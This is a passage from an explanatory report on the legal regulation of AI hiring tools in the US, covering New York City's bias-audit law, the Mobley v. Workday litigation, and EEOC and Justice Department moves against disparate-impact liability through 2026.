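New York City tried disclosure and audits before any of these states. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use automated hiring tools to tell candidates in advance, commission an independent bias audit every year and publish the results. A first violation costs up to $500 and later ones up to $1,500, with each day counted separately. In December 2025, the state comptroller's auditors reported that the city agency in charge had received two complaints in two years. They checked 32 employers' websites and found at least 17 possible violations that the agency had missed. According to Mills, the auditors also found that the city had misrouted complaints and had reviewed published bias audits only superficially. The agency has agreed to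 most of the recommendations.

A city of that size probably had only two complaints because people did not know they had anything to complain about. Compliance by employers is an unlikely explanation, given what the auditors found on the websites. Even a properly conducted audit can miss discrimination. Sellers cites Stanford research which found that a tool can pass on its overall figures and still systematically screen out Black applicants.

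### Mobley v. Workday

The other prediction was that applicants could still sue without the EEOC's help. Lockinger thought they would find "a receptive ear" in court. The main test so far is a case that began two years before the removal.

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. From 2017 he applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that screen applicants through Workday's software, and all of them rejected him. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. Mobley filed a charge with the EEOC in June 2021, and the agency dismissed it in November 2022, according to *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (Mealey's, 2025). In February 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers.

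The EEOC had explained when an employer is liable for its vendor's tool, but its documents had barely addressed whether the vendor could be liable, as Mobley claimed Workday was. Judge Rita Lin, of the federal district court in San Francisco, dismissed his first complaint because he had not adequately alleged that Workday was an employment agency. Mobley amended the complaint, and this time the EEOC supported him.

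In its April 2024 brief, the EEOC (*Brief of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission as Amicus Curiae*, 2024) took no position on whether the allegations were true. It argued that if they were, federal law covered Workday in any of three ways: as an employment agency, because it screened and referred candidates; as an indirect employer, because it controlled access to jobs; or as the employers' agent, because they had let it make part of the decision. The agency cited its own 2022 and 2023 documents on AI. According to Bloomberg Law's *Workday AI Bias Case Tests EEOC Definition of Employment Agency*, the brief was apparently the EEOC's first in a case about AI bias.

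Lin accepted the agent theory in July 2024 (*Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Lin, 2024). Title VII, the ADA and the ADEA all define an employer to include its agents, and employers traditionally reject applicants themselves, so Workday can be liable if they delegate that job to its software. Before the hearing, Lin had asked the two sides who would be responsible if a vendor knowingly sold a tool that rejected every graduate of a historically Black college. Under Workday's reading, perhaps nobody would be, because the statutes would not cover the vendor and the employer might not know what the tool was doing. Lin wrote that treating software differently from human decision-makers "would potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era".

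Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII* explains that Lin rejected the EEOC's view that Workday was an employment agency, because Mobley had found the jobs himself before he dealt with Workday. She also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, leaving disparate impact. Her ruling on agents rests on the wording of the statutes and on older court decisions, so the removal of the EEOC's documents six months later did not weaken it. As a district court ruling, it does not bind other courts, and at that stage Lin had to assume that Mobley's allegations were true.

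In May 2025 Lin let Mobley invite other people to join his age claim. Her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) set up a collective action, which people have to sign up for, whereas a class action usually includes everyone affected unless they opt out. Workday objected that employers use its tools in different ways and that applicants' qualifications vary. Lin answered that the central question for all the applicants was whether Workday's system of scoring and ranking disadvantages people over 40. The standard at this stage is low, and the only immediate consequence is that applicants receive a notice.

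A little over 15,000 people had joined the collective by November 2026. Some accounts have made it sound much larger. Sellers, for example, concludes that hundreds of millions of people could belong to it, based on a figure in the court filings of about 1.1 billion applications rejected through Workday's software.

The case widened in 2026. In March, Lin ruled that job applicants, not only employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the ADEA, according to the trade publication HR Dive. Federal appeals courts in Chicago and Atlanta have held the opposite, so this part of the case could well fail on appeal. In June, she allowed claims under California's discrimination law from people who live and applied for jobs outside the state, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. She also let one plaintiff argue that the software penalizes signs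 of illness, such as medical leave, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. Lin threw out a claim of bias against Asian Americans because the plaintiffs had added it without asking permission.

If the California ruling stands, it may help applicants in other states more than their own legislatures have. An applicant in Texas, for example, could sue a Californian vendor under Californian law without having to prove that the vendor intended to discriminate.

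Workday denies the allegations. It told Reuters that its tools make no hiring decisions and look only at qualifications, and that it tests them rigorously for harm to protected groups (Reuters, in Insurance Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). The plaintiffs asked to see the results of its bias tests. In May 2026 a magistrate judge refused, because Workday's lawyers had curated the data and attorney-client privilege therefore protected it (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). This is a serious obstacle, because workers can hardly point to a less discriminatory algorithm if the developer's lawyers control the evidence.

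In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify full classes. Workday opposed this on November 10 and asked her to break up the age collective as well. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), which links to both filings, summarizes the company's main arguments. Workday argues that, for the overwhelming majority of those who joined, there is "no evidence" that its AI features ever scored them. It also argues that employers choose whether to switch the features on, and that their recruiters decide whom to reject. Finally, it says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age because the data the two sides exchanged does not include it.

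The missing age data looks like the plaintiffs' biggest problem, since a disparate-impact case starts with a comparison between groups. Workday also argues, less convincingly, that the people who joined the lawsuit describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. But people joined because employers had turned them down, so one would expect them to report rejections from both groups of employers, whatever the software did. A useful comparison would need the success rates of all applicants, by age, with the features on and off.

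If Lin grants the motion, each of the 15,000 would have to sue alone, and few could afford to. Other lawyers are relying on consumer-reporting law, which doesn't require them to prove discrimination. In *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in California in January 2026, applicants argue that the vendor compiled profiles and scores on them without adequate disclosure, according to Mills. Lin will hear both motions in Mobley's case on March 9, 2027, four years after he sued. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated against him or anyone else.

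## How federal enforcement changed, April 2025 to December 2026

The EEOC took down its AI documents in January 2025 without criticizing the legal theory behind the one on Title VII. The administration attacked that theory three months later in a policy that was not about AI.

### The order against disparate impact

On April 23, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (Federal Register, 2025), which made it US policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". He argued that employers who fear lawsuits over unequal results will consider race when hiring, which is itself discrimination. He also wrote that the doctrine creates a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever outcomes differ. That is an exaggeration, since an employer can still win by justifying the practice that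 produced the unequal results.

Congress wrote disparate-impact liability into Title VII in 1991, and a president cannot repeal it. Trump instead told agencies to "deprioritize" enforcing any statute to the extent that it includes such liability. He gave the attorney general and the EEOC's chair 45 days, until June 7, to review their pending investigations and lawsuits. He also told the two officials to advise employers on opening jobs to people without a college education, even though the workers in *Griggs* had used disparate impact to fight unnecessary diploma requirements.

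Lucas announced in May that the EEOC would comply. In September 2025 the Associated Press obtained an internal memo with instructions for staff to close pending charges based solely on disparate impact by the end of that month. Workers whose charges the EEOC closes receive a notice that allows them to sue within 90 days, but they lose a free investigation by an agency that can demand an employer's records. This is a serious loss for a rejected applicant who suspects an algorithm of discrimination, because most of the evidence is other applicants' results, which only the employer or its vendor has.

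### The quorum and the harassment guidance

In October 2025 the Senate confirmed Brittany Panuccio, a Republican, as the EEOC's third commissioner. This restored the quorum and gave Lucas a two-to-one majority over Kalpana Kotagal, the remaining Democrat. Lucas could now try to rescind the documents that she had been unable to rescind alone.

The EEOC began with its 2024 guidance on workplace harassment. On December 29, 2025, it asked the White House office that reviews regulations for permission to rescind the guidance without taking public comments, according to Gilbert Employment Law's *EEOC Requests to Rescind Harassment Enforcement Guidance Without Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2026). The commissioners voted to rescind it in January 2026.

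That was quick for federal rulemaking, but still far more formal than the removal of the AI documents. The public knew about the plan weeks ahead and each commissioner had to take a position on the record, whereas reporters had to discover for themselves that the pages with the AI documents were gone.

### The National Enforcement Plan

The EEOC's Strategic Enforcement Plan, which still listed hiring software as a priority, remained in effect until June 4, 2026. Under the plan, staff were to look for AI systems that "intentionally exclude or adversely impact protected groups" in job advertising, recruitment or hiring, according to Mondaq's *EEOC's Strategic Enforcement Plan Prioritizes Technology Related Employment Discrimination*. Its replacement, the *National Enforcement Plan* (2026), does not mention AI.

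In its new plan, the EEOC commits not to "commence, develop, or continue to pursue" any lawsuit based on disparate impact, and to avoid the theory in investigations as far as possible. The agency acknowledges that Congress put disparate impact into Title VII, but argues that intentional discrimination is inherently worse and that it has to set priorities because it receives an average of more than 80,000 charges a year. These are fair reasons to put intentional discrimination first, but not to refuse every disparate-impact lawsuit regardless of how strong the evidence is or how many people the practice affects.

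For hiring software, that refusal matters more than the missing reference to AI. The plan allows staff to pursue cases outside its listed priorities, and a case like the one against iTutorGroup, which allegedly programmed age cutoffs into its software, would fit the priority on overt discrimination. A case over a tool that had learned its bias from past hiring decisions would fit that priority only if someone had intended the result.

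The plan could even lead the EEOC to investigate an employer for adjusting its ranking algorithm to produce a more diverse shortlist. It targets "diverse slate policies" and ways of evaluating candidates that "consider protected characteristics", and such an adjustment might well fit that description.

Lucas said in the EEOC (2026) press release that the plan directs resources toward "the most serious and consequential unlawful employment practices". Kotagal voted against it. She called it a "dramatic shift" that would harm the agency's ability to serve workers, according to DCI Consulting's *EEOC Revises National Enforcement Plan*. Brooks, DeGroff and Scroggins (2026), who are lawyers for employers, warned their clients that private plaintiffs, state attorneys general and state civil rights agencies can all still bring disparate-impact claims.

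### The Justice Department's opinion

In February 2026 Lucas asked the Justice Department whether Title VII's disparate-impact provisions were constitutional as the EEOC interpreted them. The department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, answered on June 9 that they were not. Its opinion, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), goes much further than the enforcement plan because it concerns what the law means, not just which cases to bring.

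The office's argument starts from the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, which forbids the government to discriminate by race but does not ensure equal results. Nearly every hiring practice affects some groups more than others. The office reasoned that if unequal results alone can make an employer liable, employers will make decisions based on race to avoid lawsuits, and the government will have indirectly caused discrimination that it is forbidden to practice itself. The office's main example is New Haven's decision to throw out its firefighters' exam, the subject of *Ricci v. DeStefano*.

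The office did not conclude that disparate impact has to go altogether. When one reading of a statute would raise serious constitutional problems, lawyers look for another reading that avoids them. The office found its model in *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court held that a section of the Voting Rights Act applies only where the circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination. It proposed to read Title VII in a similar way, as a means of detecting hidden intent. Drawing on *Callais*, *Griggs* and two other Supreme Court decisions, it set three limits on disparate-impact claims:

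1. An employer needs to show only that its practice is a rational or helpful way to serve a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks, SAT scores and high-school graduation requirements are presumptively job-related.
2. Workers must show, from their first complaint onward, that the specific practice they challenge caused the disparity.
3. Workers must prove that an available alternative would have less disparate impact and work equally well, cost included. If its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, they lose.

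The low bar for employers is the hardest part to reconcile with the statute. The Supreme Court put the burden of persuasion on workers in 1989, but Congress reversed that in 1991 and required employers to prove that a practice is job-related and necessary. A presumption in the employer's favor shifts much of that burden back to workers.

It would also make *Griggs* difficult to win, since diploma requirements and aptitude tests are on the office's list. The office replied that the case had involved a serious risk of intentional discrimination, because the power company had segregated its jobs by race and imposed a new test on the day Title VII took effect. That may be a fair description of the company, but the Court accepted that there was no discriminatory intent and held that this did not excuse the employer.

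The third limit also changes the law. The office itself summarizes the statute as requiring workers to identify an alternative only after the employer has justified its practice. Yet it concluded that evidence of an alternative is essential to "any imposition of liability", which requires workers to produce that evidence even when the employer has no justification.

The opinion does not discuss software, but under its reasoning a hiring tool that predicts job performance even slightly would probably meet the business necessity standard. Workers challenging a tool would have a better chance if they looked for a less discriminatory alternative among the versions the developer tried. The EEOC's 2023 warning about passing over such versions still partly holds, since the office accepts that refusing an equally effective alternative can be evidence of discrimination.

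But the office also wrote that even neutral changes count as intentional discrimination if their purpose is to alter the racial balance. An employer that learned of a less discriminatory version of its algorithm would then risk a disparate-impact lawsuit if it refused that version, and an intentional-discrimination lawsuit if it adopted it because it was less discriminatory. The opinion does not resolve this dilemma, which is much like the one the office blames on the EEOC's guidelines.

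Federal agencies generally treat the office's opinions as binding, but courts do not have to follow them. The Supreme Court has never held Title VII's disparate-impact provisions unconstitutional, and in *Ricci* it expressly left related constitutional questions open. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the opinion does not amend Title VII or end private or state-law claims.

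Sullivan & Cromwell's *DOJ Issues Opinion on Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026) quotes Lucas as saying it would provide "clarity". Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports that former leaders of the agency called it a risk to employers. The risk is plausible because an employer that stops checking its software in response to the opinion may later have to defend that software before a judge who applies the statute as courts have read it since 1991.

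### The end of the Uniform Guidelines

The EEOC began to withdraw older documents within weeks. On June 29 it rescinded its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action. Venable warned in *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) that employers could no longer use good-faith reliance on those guidelines as a defense. The AI documents had never offered that protection. In October the commissioners voted to rescind 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal records, as Colvin reported in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (2026).

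The biggest change for hiring software would be the loss of the Uniform Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule. The Office of Legal Counsel had criticized their validation rules in particular. It counted 34 essential documentation requirements for showing that test scores predict job performance, 19 for showing that a test reflects the work itself, and 25 for showing that it measures a trait the job needs. The office is right that these rules are burdensome, since few small employers could follow them without a consultant, but that is a better reason to simplify them than to eliminate them.

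According to the law firm Ogletree, the EEOC planned to rescind the interpretive part of the Guidelines through a final rule in November 2026, effective in January 2027, and did not invite public comment. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the agency had sent the rescission to the White House for review. The agency appears not to have issued a final rule by early December 2026, so the Guidelines were probably still in force at the EEOC.

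If the rule becomes final, employers will lose the standard way to prove that a test is job-related. They will still have to prove it when someone sues, because both the worker's claim and the employer's defense are in the statute. Ogletree thinks courts may keep using the Guidelines' principles, which reflect decades of research on testing, but this is uncertain. The rule may therefore leave employers with well-validated tools worse off, and it would remove an official standard that employers with unvalidated tools don't meet.

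The EEOC has said that its rescission would not affect how other agencies use the Guidelines, but this had little practical significance by the fall of 2026. The other three agencies that adopted the Guidelines were the Justice Department, the Labor Department and the Civil Service Commission, whose successor in federal hiring is the Office of Personnel Management (OPM). OPM removed references to the Guidelines from its regulations because of the June opinion, effective July 31, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*.

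The Labor Department dropped its copy of the Guidelines along with the rest of its rules under the 1965 order on federal contractors. HR Daily Advisor reports that these were the department's only regulations containing the Guidelines. The department's *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations* took effect on October 26. That left the Justice Department, whose lawyers had just called the Guidelines unconstitutional.

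In July the commissioners voted 2 to 1 to propose ending the annual reports in which larger employers count their workers by race and sex (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). These reports cover employees, not rejected applicants, so they provide little information about how a screening tool performs.

A less prominent proposal on the EEOC's agenda matters more here because it would end the Guidelines' requirement that employers keep the records needed to analyze a selection procedure by race, sex and ethnicity. Without such records, nobody can apply the four-fifths rule or any other test of adverse impact. Ogletree advises employers to keep collecting the data, but under attorney-client privilege. That would only partly help workers, since privilege kept Workday's bias tests from the plaintiffs in *Mobley*.

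### The ADA document stands on different ground

The EEOC's 2023 document on Title VII dealt only with disparate impact and took its method from the Uniform Guidelines. Once the agency had renounced disparate impact and set out to rescind the Guidelines, it had little reason to restore the document. Those reasons do not apply to the 2022 document on disability, which the agency removed on the same day.

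Much of the 2022 document concerns reasonable accommodation, which the ADA requires directly. An applicant who asks for accommodation does not need to prove disparate impact or produce statistics about other disabled people. The ban on medical questions before a job offer is also separate from disparate impact. The EEOC can enforce both rules under its new plan, which lists "mass denials of accommodations" as an example of a priority. A large employer whose software ignored every request for an accessible test would seem to fit that example.

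Screen-out claims are less secure than accommodation claims. The ADA forbids tests that "screen out or tend to screen out" disabled people unless the test is job-related and consistent with business necessity. This resembles disparate impact, and the Supreme Court cited the provision in *Raytheon v. Hernandez* (2003) in confirming that the ADA allows disparate-impact claims. Neither Trump's April 2025 order nor the EEOC's plan limits the retreat from disparate impact to Title VII. EEOC staff could therefore drop a claim that a personality test tends to reject people with depression, while pursuing one from a blind applicant who asked for an alternative to a video-game test and got no answer.

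The constitutional argument against disparate impact hardly applies to the ADA. The Office of Legal Counsel set age discrimination aside because age is not a "suspect class", meaning a category, such as race, that courts examine with special strictness when the government uses it. The office did not mention the ADA, but the Supreme Court held in 1985 that disability is not a suspect class either. The ADA also requires employers to consider a person's disability in order to accommodate it, so the worry that the law pushes employers to notice a protected characteristic makes little sense there.

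The ADA's rules are also harder for the EEOC to abandon. The agency's disability regulations can bind employers, as its *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* acknowledges, and they repeat the ADA's ban on tests that screen out people with disabilities. None of the ten items on the agency's 2026 agenda would change them. So the EEOC could put most of the 2022 document back online without contradicting its enforcement plan or the Justice Department's opinion, but as of March 2026 it had not.
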